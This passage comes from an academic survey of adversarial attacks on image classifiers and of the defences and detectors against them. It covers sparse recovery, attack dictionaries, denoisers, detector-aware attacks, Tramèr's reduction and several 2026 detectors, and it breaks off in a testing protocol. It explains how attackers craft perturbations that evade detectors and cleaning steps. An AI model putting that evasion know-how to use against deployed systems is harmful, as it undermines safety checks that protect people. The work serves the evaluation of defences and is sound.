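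They measured concentration by the effective support, which is the squared l1 size divided by the squared l2 size. If k values all change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, the effective support is k. Changes of 0.3 and 0.1 have an effective support of 0.16/0.10 = 1.6, which is less than 2 because the first change is larger. The table shows medians for one of the attacks, APGD, with the capped and uncapped versions matched to the same l1 size.

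| Classifier | Version | Largest change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Uncapped | 0.306 | 37 of 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Capped | 0.063 | 90 of 3,072 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Uncapped | 0.457 | 215 of 150,528 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Capped | 0.016 | 1,770 of 150,528 |

Even the capped attacks are fairly sparse, with an effective support of about 1% to 3% of the values. They are hard for a sparse-error detector to catch because each change is so small. On ImageNet, the cap of 4/255 cut the attack's success rate only from 89% to 85%.

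An l1 budget of 20 allows 1,275 changes of 4/255. With noise of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.06, these changes would add about 14 flagged values to the usual count of about 400. That count already varies by about 20 by chance. The residual energy would rise by 0.5%, only 1.4 times its chance variation, so even a detector with perfect knowledge of the noise would often miss the attack. The uncapped attack, with changes as large as 0.457, would be much easier to find.

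To succeed, the attack has to account for the cap from the start. With a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 91.9% of images when it searched under the cap, but on only 3.8% when Shirian and colleagues ran it without a cap and then clipped the large changes. A defence that trims large changes could therefore look almost perfect when tested on ready-made attacks but still fail against an attack designed to get around it.

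These success rates depend on how well the attacks search. On one transformer network, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search evidently missed many successful attacks.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, limited the lp size of attacks and varied p. The lp size of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute entries raised to the power p, so values of p between 1 and 2 give sizes between the l1 and l2 sizes. They attacked nine types of network on four datasets, each time at the strength that reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value. They measured how unequally each attack distributed its changes, so that many tiny changes would count for little.

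Attacks became smoother as p rose from 1, levelling off at about 1.4. They were most concentrated near p = 1.3, not at p = 1 as one might expect. This peak calls for some caution because the study used one algorithm at p = 1 and another for higher values, and its accounts of which produced sparser attacks conflict. The study also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so the averages show where concentration peaks but not how concentrated the attacks are.

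Adversarial training can change how sparse successful attacks are, depending on the attacks used in training. Duhme and colleagues trained networks on lp attacks with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. Successful attacks on these networks with p near 1 had to alter almost the whole image, counting every nonzero change. For these networks, an l1 limit gives almost no assurance that the error is sparse.

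In the experiments of Shirian and colleagues, capping changes at 32/255 only slightly reduced attack success against a network trained on l1 attacks. But against two networks trained on l-infinity attacks, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, probably because these networks had learned to resist small changes everywhere, so the attack needed some large ones. The evidence is mixed, because a second attack, SLIDE, lost little success under a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet network. However, SLIDE fooled that network on only 44 of 731 images, too few to say much about attacks in general.

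### Does compression or denoising remove the change?

A system might not need to find e if it can clean every image before classifying it. A faint texture over the whole image looks more like noise than part of a photograph, so compression or denoising might remove it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses the same idea for detection, by simplifying the input and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

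Compression can remove most of a dense perturbation if the perturbation's signs are random, because its energy is then spread about evenly over all the waves that make up an image. Keeping 5% of the waves keeps about 5% of that energy, which reduces the length of an 8/255 perturbation from 12.2 to about 2.7. In the five readings, replacing 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.1 with their mean, 2.02, lowers the score from 2.5 to 2.02, close to its clean value of 2.

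Rounding can work even better on some images, such as handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues note that nearly all pixels in these digits are either ink or background. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would therefore undo almost all of the 0.25 shifts in their experiments.

Rounding is less effective on photographs, which contain many intermediate values. Suppose we round each value to one of eight levels spaced 1/7 apart, and the clean values are spread evenly. A shift of 8/255 leaves 78% of the rounded values unchanged but moves the other 22% by a whole level. The average change is 0.22 × 1/7, or about 0.031, the same as before rounding. Rounding has turned a small change everywhere into a larger change at about 33,000 values, and a linear score moves just as far on average.

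More generally, cleaning followed by classification is itself a classifier, with its own most damaging perturbation. If cleaning uses a matrix P to project y onto the clean signals, the score w·y becomes w·Py = (Pw)·y. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε can then move the score by up to ε‖Pw‖₁.

For the five readings, P replaces each reading with their mean, so every entry of Pw is 0.2. The largest possible shift falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which the attacker achieves by adding 0.1 to every reading. Cleaning helps because the classifier mostly responds to an alternating pattern that no clean signal contains. If all five weights were 1, Pw would equal w and cleaning would not reduce the largest shift. A useful classifier has to respond to differences between clean pictures, so cleaning cannot remove everything that affects it. Attackers can also choose perturbations that compression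 keeps, and Duhme and colleagues cite earlier methods that search only among smooth, low-frequency perturbations.

Compression also can't replace sparse-error correction. Bafna and colleagues point out that a single pixel with an extreme value can affect the largest waves, which compression keeps. The compressed picture may then be very different from the original.

Defences in general have a discouraging record. In 2019, Ford and colleagues knew of only one method, adversarial training, whose robustness gains a third party had confirmed. Two years later, Croce and Hein wrote that most proposed defences without some form of adversarial training had turned out not to be robust. Neither statement measures how well compression works, and a fair test would have to attack the cleaning step and the classifier together.

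## Can a spread-out perturbation be described sparsely in another dictionary?

The sign attack that made l1 regression return the wrong value changed five readings of 2 to 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.1. The error has no zero entries, but it is 0.1 times a single pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1, 1). A decoder whose dictionary contains this pattern and the constant signal can solve for the signal's value f and the pattern's coefficient c. The first reading gives f + c = 2.1 and the second gives f − c = 1.9, so f = 2 and c = 0.1. A perturbation that changes every pixel can therefore be sparse in a dictionary if it combines a few patterns that the defender knows in advance.

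Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, apply this idea to attacks with an l1, l2 or l-infinity limit. Their model is

y = Af + Dc

The columns of A are training images, grouped into one block per class, as in the face methods. The columns of D are perturbations, which the defender makes by attacking the classifier at each training image under each of the three limits. The defender groups these into one block per class and attack type, so a database of 38 people gives 38 signal blocks and 114 attack blocks.

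An attacked picture of one person should need only one block from A and one from D. The method looks for such a representation by minimising the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the coefficient blocks. Two coefficients of 3 and 4 add 5 to this sum if they are in the same block and 7 if they are in different blocks, whereas they would add 7 to an l1 penalty either way. The penalty therefore discourages using more blocks but allows many columns within a block. Without it, the model could fit almost any image, because it has far more columns than there are pixels. For handwritten digits, it has 40 blocks of 200 columns, or 8,000 in total, for only 784 pixels.

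In practice the solver allows a small fitting error. It starts with no blocks. At each step it adds the signal block and the attack block that best match the current residual, then refits the coefficients. It then selects the class whose signal block, together with the recovered attack, leaves the smallest residual. It selects the attack type from that class's attack blocks in the same way.

### Why attacks on similar images share directions

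D contains only attacks on training images, but it must also be able to reproduce an attack on a new image. Thaker and colleagues' argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Images that turn on the same units form a linear region, within which the network's outputs are a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant.

Within one region, let P be the matrix whose columns are the pixel weights for each class's score. The gradient of the loss at any image in the region is P times a vector with one entry per class, so these gradients lie in the span of P's columns. For ten digits, that span has at most ten dimensions, however many pixels there are. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for an image of class 1 is the probability of class 2 times the difference between P's two columns. Every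 class 1 image in the region therefore has the same gradient direction, which can be computed from a single training image.

With more classes, the region must contain enough training images for their gradients to span the new image's gradient. Thaker and colleagues also assume that the training images in a region all belong to one class. They cite work showing that developers can train ReLU networks to have large linear regions, but they trained their own networks in the usual way. A single layer of 256 units has 2^256 possible on-off patterns, or about 10^77, so a new image may well share its region with no training image.

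The argument also fits some attacks better than others. A one-step l2 attack is a multiple of the gradient, so it stays in the shared subspace, but a one-step l-infinity attack keeps only the gradient's signs and can leave that subspace. Suppose two training images have gradients (3, −1, 1) and (−1, 3, 1), and a new image's gradient is their average, (1, 1, 1). The sign attack on the new image is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). The training attacks are multiples of (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), and no combination of those gives (1, 1, 1). Attacks with many steps can also cross from one region into another. D is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

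### When do the right blocks win?

Even if the right blocks can reproduce an input, other blocks might do so at a lower cost. Thaker and colleagues prove that recovery succeeds when one angle is smaller than another. The smaller one has to be the covering radius, which is the largest angle between any direction in the span of the correct blocks and the nearest column in those blocks, counting each column together with its opposite. The larger one has to be the smallest angle between that span and any column outside the correct blocks. (The theorem uses a version of these angles that averages over the columns of a block.)

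In the five readings, the constant and alternating patterns are 78.5° apart, and the worst-covered direction in their plane lies 50.8° from the nearest pattern or its opposite. A column for an attack that moves only the first reading makes an angle of 54.7° with the plane. This is more than 50.8°, so the condition holds. A column for an attack on the second reading alone makes an angle of only 45°, so the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The decoder would still succeed with the two patterns and this last column, because the three are linearly independent and at most one combination of them fits any input.

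For images, the condition requires training examples varied enough to cover every direction well, and classes and attack types that differ clearly from one another. Faces are a favourable case because aligned photographs of one person can be described with only a few dimensions. If the attack lies in the span of the signal, no decoder can separate the two, but the class may still be recoverable because the attack blocks are also class-specific.

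### Results on faces and digits

Thaker and colleagues tested the method on Extended Yale B and MNIST. They made the attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves back within the permitted limit after any step that exceeds it. The table shows the percentage of attacked pictures that each classifier labelled correctly, and the percentage for which the method identified the right attack type. "Images only" is a block-sparse classifier that uses A without D. The last four rows cover attacks that had no columns in D.

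| Test | Undefended network | Images only | Images and attacks | Attack type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, l-infinity | 15.1 | 79 | 97 | 52 |
| Faces, l2 | 4.2 | 51 | 96 | 76 |
| Faces, l1 | 53.7 | 81 | 96 | 39 |
| **Faces, average** | 24.3 | 70.3 | 96.3 | 55.7 |
| Digits, l-infinity | 0.03 | 54 | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| Digits, l2 | 44.1 | 76 | 85.3 | 46.0 |
| Digits, l1 | 42.0 | 75 | 86.0 | 36.6 |
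| **Digits, average** | 28.7 | 68.3 | 82.8 | 51.9 |
| Digits, MIM (l-infinity) | 0.02 | 59.5 | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| Digits, Carlini–Wagner (l2) | 0 | 89.1 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Digits, DDN (l2) | 0 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| **Digits, average of these three** | 0 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 65.7 |

The rise from 24.3% to 96.3% on faces overstates what the attack dictionary contributes. Of those 72 points, 46 come from replacing the network with a classifier that knows nothing about attacks. The attacks targeted the network, so part of the gain only shows that they transfer badly to a very different program. The remaining 26 points are better evidence for D. So is a test in which the original network labelled the repaired faces: it was right for 91% of them when the decoder had modelled the attack, and for 2.3% when it had not. (The strength of one attack on faces is uncertain, because the l-infinity limit is 0.02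 in the results and 0.1 in the appendix.)

On digits, the method labels 94% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 99% for the network. Under attack, it averages 82.8%, compared with 73.6% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. But that network did better on the l-infinity attacks it had trained on, with 90.3% against the method's 77.3%. Researchers usually test adversarially trained networks with attacks computed on the networks themselves, which is a harder test than the method faced.

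The three attacks missing from D hardly reduced accuracy, and the method still identified their type more often than not. But all three use l2 or l-infinity limits, so they closely resemble attacks in D. Against the two l2 attacks, the classifier without D did slightly better than the one with it.

### Naming an attack is different from noticing one

Thaker and colleagues call the part of their method that identifies the attack type an attack detector, but its only possible outputs are l1, l2 and l-infinity, so it would assign an attack type to every clean picture. Random guessing among three types is right a third of the time, so the accuracies of 39% and 36.6% on l1 attacks are only slightly better than chance. Stronger attacks are easier to tell apart, but they make the picture harder to label.

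An operator could turn the decoder into a detector by scoring each input by the length of Dc, the recovered attack, and using clean images to set a threshold. The false-alarm rate is an open question. Clean images will also get nonzero scores, because no clean test image is an exact mixture of training images and some of the thousands of attack columns will fit part of the difference.

The method also needs the attacked network's gradients. A defender has them for its own model but must rebuild D whenever the model changes. An attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model may use directions that D does not contain. The theory assumes one attack type at a time.

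Scaling up is harder still. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, three attack types and 200 columns per block, the two dictionaries would together have 800,000 columns of 150,528 values, or about 480 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Mixtures of photographs also describe arbitrary scenes badly, as the previous sections explained. A linear model may not fit the attack directions well either. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) found that a linear subspace captured gradients on larger images much less well than a nonlinear one learned by an autoencoder.

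### Recovering the picture without a list of attacks

Compressive recovery needs no attack dictionary because it makes assumptions only about the clean picture and the size of the error. *Compressive Recovery Defense* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2020) extends the approach of Bafna and colleagues from few-pixel attacks to l2 and l-infinity attacks. For l2 attacks, it uses basis pursuit, which searches the pictures within a set distance of the input for the one whose wave coefficients have the smallest l1 norm. For l-infinity attacks, it uses a version of the Dantzig selector, which in its standard form limits how strongly the difference between the input and the recovered picture may correlate with any one wave.

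Their guarantees hold however the attacker generates the error, whereas D helps only against attacks resembling its columns. However, these guarantees are only for approximate recovery. In the five readings, a decoder designed for a constant signal and an error of at most 0.1 per reading can estimate the signal to within 0.1 for any such attack. The decoder built for the alternating pattern recovers the exact value, 2, but only if the attacker uses that pattern.

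The best choice of waves depends on the attack. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) analyses a defence that keeps only a picture's main waves before classifying it, and concludes that each wave should be localised if the attacker knows the defence. An attacker who can shift every pixel by ε can move a wave's coefficient by up to ε times the wave's l1 norm. For a 784-pixel digit, a wave with entries of ±1/28 everywhere has an l1 norm of 28, while one confined to a 4 by 4 square, with entries of ±1/4, has an l1 norm of 4, so the attacker can move the spread-out wave's coefficient seven times as far. An attack on one pixel affects the spread-out wave less, because a full-range change moves its coefficient by only 1/28, compared with up to 1/4 for the localised wave. The proof for few-pixel attacks therefore required waves that cover the whole picture.

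A defender who doesn't know which limit the attacker kept to has to choose a recovery algorithm. *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) automates this choice, using the residual at each step to select the algorithm, and tests the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) replaces fixed waves with components learned from data, each involving few pixels. Projecting an input onto these components removes part of a perturbation without identifying it.

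### Learning to estimate the perturbation

For ImageNet photographs, a neural network can replace both dictionaries. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, train a denoiser on pairs of clean and attacked images, using three attacks on five classifiers to make the attacked ones. The denoiser's output estimates x, and the input minus that output estimates e.

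Training the denoiser only to match the clean pixels worked poorly. Its output was an average Euclidean distance of 9.3 from the clean image, and the classifier gave it the clean image's label only 42.8% of the time. Gong and colleagues then added two requirements. The classifier should give the denoised image the same label as the clean one, and it should give the clean image plus the estimated perturbation the same label as the attacked one. The average distance rose to 13.0, but the classifier now gave the denoised image the clean label 85.7% of the time, and the estimated perturbation reproduced the attack's effect 80.4% of the time. A denoiser can therefore remove more of what misleads the classifier even when its output is further from the clean image.

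Gong and colleagues consider detection easier than this task because a rough distance is often enough to flag an input. They suggest running a detector first and passing the flagged inputs to the denoiser, which reportedly does little harm to clean images flagged by mistake. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) also starts with a flagged input. It attacks the input again, pushing it away from its current label until the label changes. This may restore the correct label, but Gong and colleagues point out that such a counter-attack need not recover the original perturbation.

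An estimate of e also helps to identify the attack. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) found that a classifier could identify the attack algorithm and its size limit when given the true perturbation. A classifier given only the attacked image could do this only when the perturbation was large. *SHERLOC* (2026) argues that earlier work of this kind depends on lp-bounded attacks and strong assumptions about how the attacker optimises, and it learns the structure of the perturbations instead.

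The denoiser restored 94.6% of clean labels under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks absent from its training. This high rate is evidently due in part to the perturbations being easier to undo, because the plain denoiser's rate also rose, from 42.8% to 84.7%. When Gong and colleagues tried an attack that took the denoiser into account and could change each value by up to 20/255, the share of clean labels restored fell to 36.3%, only about three points above the plain denoiser's.

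## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Suppose an attacker knows the dictionary A of a detector that models its inputs as y = Af + e. The attacker can pick any vector c and add the error e = Ac to the input. The estimate of f then moves by c, and the residual doesn't change.

The proof takes two lines. For every g,

(y + Ac) − A(g + c) = y − Ag

so g + c leaves the same residual on the altered input as g leaves on the original. If g was the best explanation before the attack, g + c is the best one after it.

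This holds for every method that chooses g from the residual alone, including least squares, l1 regression and Huber's loss. Suppose A has two columns, the first containing five ones and the second containing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that Af is a straight line whose intercept and slope are the entries of f. The attacker chooses c = (1, 0.5), which adds 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 to the five readings.

| | Before | After |
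|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 12 |
| l1 estimate (intercept, slope) | (2, 0) | (3, 0.5) |
| l1 residuals | 0, 0, 0, 0, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 7 |
| Least-squares estimate | (0.6, 1.4) | (1.6, 1.9) |
| Least-squares residuals | 1.4, 0, −1.4, −2.8, 2.8 | 1.4, 0, −1.4, −2.8, 2.8 |

The l1 detector still flags the fifth reading, which was faulty before the attack, but does not detect that the attacker has since changed all five. The attacker needed to know A but not f or the readings.

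This result became prominent in 2009, when Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter applied it to electric power grids. A control centre estimates the electrical state of the grid from meter readings and uses the residual to find faulty meters. An attacker who knows how the network is connected and can alter the right meters can shift the estimate without changing the residual.

A penalty on f, as in the face methods, breaks the exact symmetry, because g + c may have a larger penalty than g, but it does not remove the problem. Covering most of a face with a photograph of another enrolled person still works as an attack, because the added error is close to a difference between two signals in the dictionary.

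### How many sensors can the attacker reach?

To add Ac, the attacker must control every sensor at which Ac is nonzero. If the attacker controls at most q sensors and every nonzero vector in the range of A has more than q nonzero entries, the attacker cannot add an error with zero residual. In the straight-line example, a nonzero line can be zero at only one of the five positions, so every nonzero Ac changes at least four readings. An attack on three otherwise perfect readings therefore always leaves a residual.

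Correcting the readings requires a stricter condition, that every such vector has more than 2q nonzero entries. For example, the readings 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0 could come from a flat line at zero with two errors, or from the line 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with two errors. A detector can detect that something is wrong, but no algorithm can determine which line is right. With five readings on a line, correction is guaranteed only for a single error.

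Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi extended this idea to physical systems that change over time in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012). Their estimator draws on Candes and Tao's l1 decoding and is efficient to compute, unlike most earlier methods for this problem. They show that a standard feedback controller can use its estimates to keep the system stable under attack.

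Knowing how a system moves can raise the number of attacked sensors the system can tolerate. Suppose three sensors measure a cart's position and two measure its speed, and an attacker controls the same one of the five throughout. At a single instant, one speed sensor might read 0 and the other 1 metre per second, and nothing shows which is right. A second later, the position sensors show whether the cart has moved. A different speed would change the readings of only two sensors at one instant, but of all five over two instants. A different starting position would change the readings of three. The smallest number affected therefore rises from two to three, which by the rule above is enough to correct one attacked sensor.

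The same reasoning applies to cameras if the attacker can alter only part of the view, for example with a sticker. It does not apply to someone who edits the image file, because that attacker controls every pixel value.

### Wrong inputs that look normal

A learned detector has no matrix A, but it still treats a set of inputs as normal. For an autoencoder, these are the inputs it reproduces almost exactly. The attack succeeds if the attacker can produce one of these inputs that also makes the perception model err.

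The discussion of autoencoders used strips of 20 pixels, in which a normal strip is black except for one white pixel. An attacker who blackens that pixel and whitens another changes only two values. The result is still a normal strip, but its white pixel is in the wrong position, and the autoencoder reproduces it with no residual. No detector could find this error from the strip alone, however well it had learned what normal strips look like.

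Detectors that use a classifier's features can also accept inputs that look odd to a person if their features look normal. In the two-dimensional example for ViM, a typical picture of the first class has features near (4, 0.5). If an attacker can alter its pixels so that the features become (−4, 0.3), the classifier assigns the picture to the second class with high confidence, and the ViM score is 0.17, lower than for a typical training image.

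The attacker can calculate a suitable error directly with a linear detector, but has to search for one with neural networks. If the search fails, the detector may be robust or the search may have been poor, and readers cannot tell which from a published detection rate.

### Retests of published defences

The field's history suggests that detectors are often tested with poor searches for attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors proposed in seven papers over the previous year. Many missed attacks by an adversary who did not know the detectors existed. All ten failed once the attacks took the detector into account, even when the attacker could not see inside the system. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors relied on are not intrinsic to adversarial examples, contrary to what the detectors' inventors had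 thought.

A year later, researchers found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Such a defence makes the gradient useless for guiding the attacker's search without making the model much harder to fool. Attacks that allowed for this got around all seven, at least in part.

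By 2020, researchers usually tested their defences against attacks designed for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* still circumvented thirteen recent defences whose inventors had attempted such tests, including the sparse-recovery method of Bafna and colleagues. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so the paper argues that this kind of testing can't be automated, because each attack needs careful tuning to the defence.

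*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) shows that some of the work of designing adaptive attacks can be automated. Its program splits known attacks into reusable parts and searches for a combination that suits a given defence. On all 24 defences tested, the program roughly matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and on 10 of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples. Testing with a standard set of attacks can therefore badly overstate robustness, but a failed search by this program would not prove that a defence is sound either.

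In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still found no defence that is scalable, provable and robust in practice. It names two kinds that survive attacks designed for them: adversarial training and certificates based on adding random noise. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and reduces accuracy on clean inputs. The certificates take a lot of computation and usually cover only changes even smaller than those already too small for a person to see.

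Besides the use of attacks that ignore the detector, the retests point to several mistakes that make a detector look better than it is:

- **The search gets stuck.** If a defence rounds pixel values, for instance, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient wrongly indicates that no change would help. The attack fails even if a slightly larger change would succeed.
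- **The results are averaged in the wrong order.** Suppose one attack fools the system on half of the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Reporting the stronger attack gives an accuracy of 50%, although every image has an attack that works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends choosing the best attack for each image first and then averaging, which gives 0%.
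- **The defence changes after the test.** The same paper defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the designers then repair the defence, they need a new attack designed for the repaired version.

### Why robust detection is so ambitious

A detector can reject an input instead of classifying it, but Tramèr's reduction shows that this advantage is limited, because it converts a detector robust to changes of up to ε into a slow classifier robust to changes of up to ε/2.

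Suppose each input is a single number. Clean inputs equal 0 for class A and 10 for class B, and the classifier's boundary is 5. An attacker who can change an input by up to 8 can turn a 0 into an 8, which the classifier labels B. No classifier could be robust to changes this large, because an attacker could produce a 5 from either class. But a detector that accepts only numbers within 1 of 0 or 10 is robust. The nearest accepted input with the label B is 9, which the attacker can't reach from 0.

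From this detector we can build a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 4. Given an input of 4, the classifier searches all numbers from 0 to 8, finds that the detector accepts those from 0 to 1, and returns their label, A. Given 6, it searches from 2 to 10 and returns B. If the input was changed by at most 4, every number searched is within 4 + 4 = 8 of the clean input, and the detector accepts no mislabeled input that close.

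We can also build a detector from the classifier by rejecting any input within 4 of one that the classifier labels differently. With the boundary at 5, this rejects the numbers between 1 and 9, which gives the same protection as the original detector. Similarly, we can detect about twice as many attacked sensors as we can correct.

The argument applies image by image, so it still holds for systems that sometimes fail. A system fails on an image if it rejects or mislabels the clean version, or if it accepts and mislabels an altered version within distance ε. If a system rejects 5% of clean images, mislabels 3%, and accepts and mislabels an altered version of another 12%, it fails on 20%, so the new classifier is right on at least 80% of images under every change of up to ε/2. A detection result for changes of up to 8/255 therefore implies a classification result for changes of up to 4/255,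 which researchers can compare with the best known classifiers.

For the 12 of 14 published detectors that failed this comparison, it is much more likely that the original tests missed attacks than that the detectors were breakthroughs. If their claims were true, robust classification would be possible with surprisingly little data, because the new classifier would need no more training data than the detector did.

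The reduction does not rule out useful detectors. For an image of 150,528 values, each of which can shift by up to four brightness steps either way, the search covers up to 9^150,528 images, a number with more than 143,000 digits. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if every robust classifier were impractically slow. The definition of robustness is also very strict because it covers every perturbation within ε, so a detector that fails to meet it may still catch fog, a faulty sensor, or an attacker who doesn't know the detector and gets only a few attempts. The reduction concerns decisions about one input at a time, so it does not directly limit a detector that looks for signs of attack across a batch.

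### Four detectors from 2026

Several recent detectors have been tested against attackers who know the detector. The four below are general-purpose methods that do not try to recover e or assume that it is sparse. Their inventors ran all of the tests.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of inputs by comparing its features in the classifier with those of a reference set of clean images. One statistic measures how spread out the feature vectors are. For the other, USAD adds random noise to each image many times and measures how the features respond, because attacked images tend to lie near a decision boundary and react less stably. To set a threshold, USAD pools the batch with the reference set, shuffles the images into new groups many times, and finds the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. At most 5% of clean batches then cause a false alarm, provided they come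 from the same distribution as the reference set.

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) protects vision-language models, which represent images and text in a shared space. It scores each input by how far its representation lies from those of a batch of clean inputs. One version (k-NN) averages the distances to the ten nearest clean images. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

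The signature-guided verifier is a second network that checks the label chosen by the classifier. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) start with a copy of the classifier and train the copy on images altered to fool both networks. If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, set for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

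In *GraphRectify*, the same two researchers (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) designed a detector that an operator can keep when replacing the classifier. They take features from four depths of a network and train the detector on the relationships between them. Small additional networks then adjust a new classifier's features to suit the existing detector.

| Detector | Judges | False-alarm rate | Ordinary attack | Detector-aware attack |
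|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | Batch of 10 | 5% of batches | 100% of batches detected | 81.8% detected |
| GeoDetect, k-NN | One input | Not fixed | AUROC 0.96 to 1.00 | AUROC 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Signature-guided verifier | One input | 5.1% to 5.6% | Not reported | 42.5% to 48.8% detected |
| GraphRectify | One input | Not fixed | Not reported | AUROC 0.88 on average |

The attacks in the table change each pixel value by at most 4/255 for USAD and 8/255 for the others. The GeoDetect row covers attacks on the image representation alone and on image and text together. The rows do not rank the detectors, because the detectors protect different models and their results use different measures. The last two rows have no ordinary attack for comparison, so the drop is unknown.

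#### What USAD gains from batches

Testing images in batches lets USAD combine weak evidence from many images. Under the same detector-aware attack, it detected 99.8% of batches of 20 images and all batches of 30 or more. Using both statistics also helped. For batches of ten, the attack cut the detection rate of the spread statistic alone from 100% to 18.6%, because it could suppress that statistic. The noise statistic's detection rate fell only from 48.6% to 38.8%.

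USAD did much worse against a different detector-aware attack, based on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searched for the smallest change that would fool the classifier and evade the detector. USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50 images, although a recent detector that judges images individually caught none. The changes had an average Euclidean length of only 0.072, compared with up to 0.87 for a shift of 4/255 on images of this size. The smaller changes, rather than the evasion, may explain at least part of the drop, since the spread statistic alone had caught only about half of such batches under ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks.

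An attacker can also send fewer altered images. Zhou and colleagues tested this with ordinary attacks of 8/255. USAD raised an alarm 65% of the time when five images in a batch of 50 were attacked, but when only one was attacked, the rate fell to 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Larger batches help only up to a point. USAD's ability to detect an attack depends on nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m the number in the batch. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 images raises this value from 33 to 91, and it can never reach 100. If the share of attacked images is halved, the value must be roughly four times as large for USAD to detect the attack equally well.

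USAD therefore suits detecting sustained attacks on a service that receives many queries from one source. It is much less useful for a car, where one misread sign may cause harm. Its false-alarm guarantee also depends on the reference set. When Zhou and colleagues tried CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes, the two statistics flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches instead of 5%. Resetting the thresholds on these photographs fixed this in that test. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each statistic still detected more than 99% of batches under an ordinary attack.

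#### Reading the other three results

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust to detector-aware attacks, but the k-NN results do not support this, because an AUROC of 0.51 is almost the same as guessing. The LID version was more robust in most cases, though for one model and dataset its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.32, so it usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

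Some of the higher LID results may reflect a weak attack. For attacks on the combined image-and-text representation, the AUROC rose when the attack was designed to evade the detector, for example from 0.74 to 0.90 on one model. A competent attacker would use the ordinary attack if it were harder to detect. For two of the four models, the attack was also optimised against a version of LID that used 20 neighbours, while the detector used 100.

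The verifier missed more than half of the attacks in the table, but four simpler detectors, each attacked directly, missed 97% to 100%. Its advantage comes from training on detector-aware attacks. Without that training, it missed 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 instead of 53.8%. This fits Tramèr's result, because the verifier is an adversarially trained classifier. As is usual for such classifiers, it is less accurate on clean inputs, at 85.7% compared with about 93% for the original network. The activation "signatures" that give the method its name improved clean accuracy but made detection slightly worse.

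The verifier did not do well against every kind of attack. When attacks were limited by Euclidean length, it missed about 95% of them on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number pictures, but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The size of the attacks may explain much of this difference. A limit of 3.0 allows a change about 1.7 times as long as shifting every pixel value by 8/255 in a 32 by 32 colour image, but only about 0.6 times as long as the same shift in a 96 by 96 image, the usual size for STL-10.

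GraphRectify's average AUROC of 0.88 is the highest of the three detectors that judge single inputs, but there are reasons for caution. A simple one-step attack reduced the AUROC to 0.84, while a 100-step attack left it at 0.91. More steps should make it easier to evade the detector, but here they may have helped mainly with fooling the classifier, since the attack gave both goals equal weight. At its standard threshold, GraphRectify judged 70.8% of inputs correctly, far below what a continuously running system needs.

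### A protocol for a credible test

These results suggest a test that someone other than the detector's designers could run:

1. **Freeze the system and state the limits.** Fix the perception model, the detector and the threshold before designing the attack. State what the attacker may change and assume full knowledge of the system. If the designers change anything afterwards, start again.

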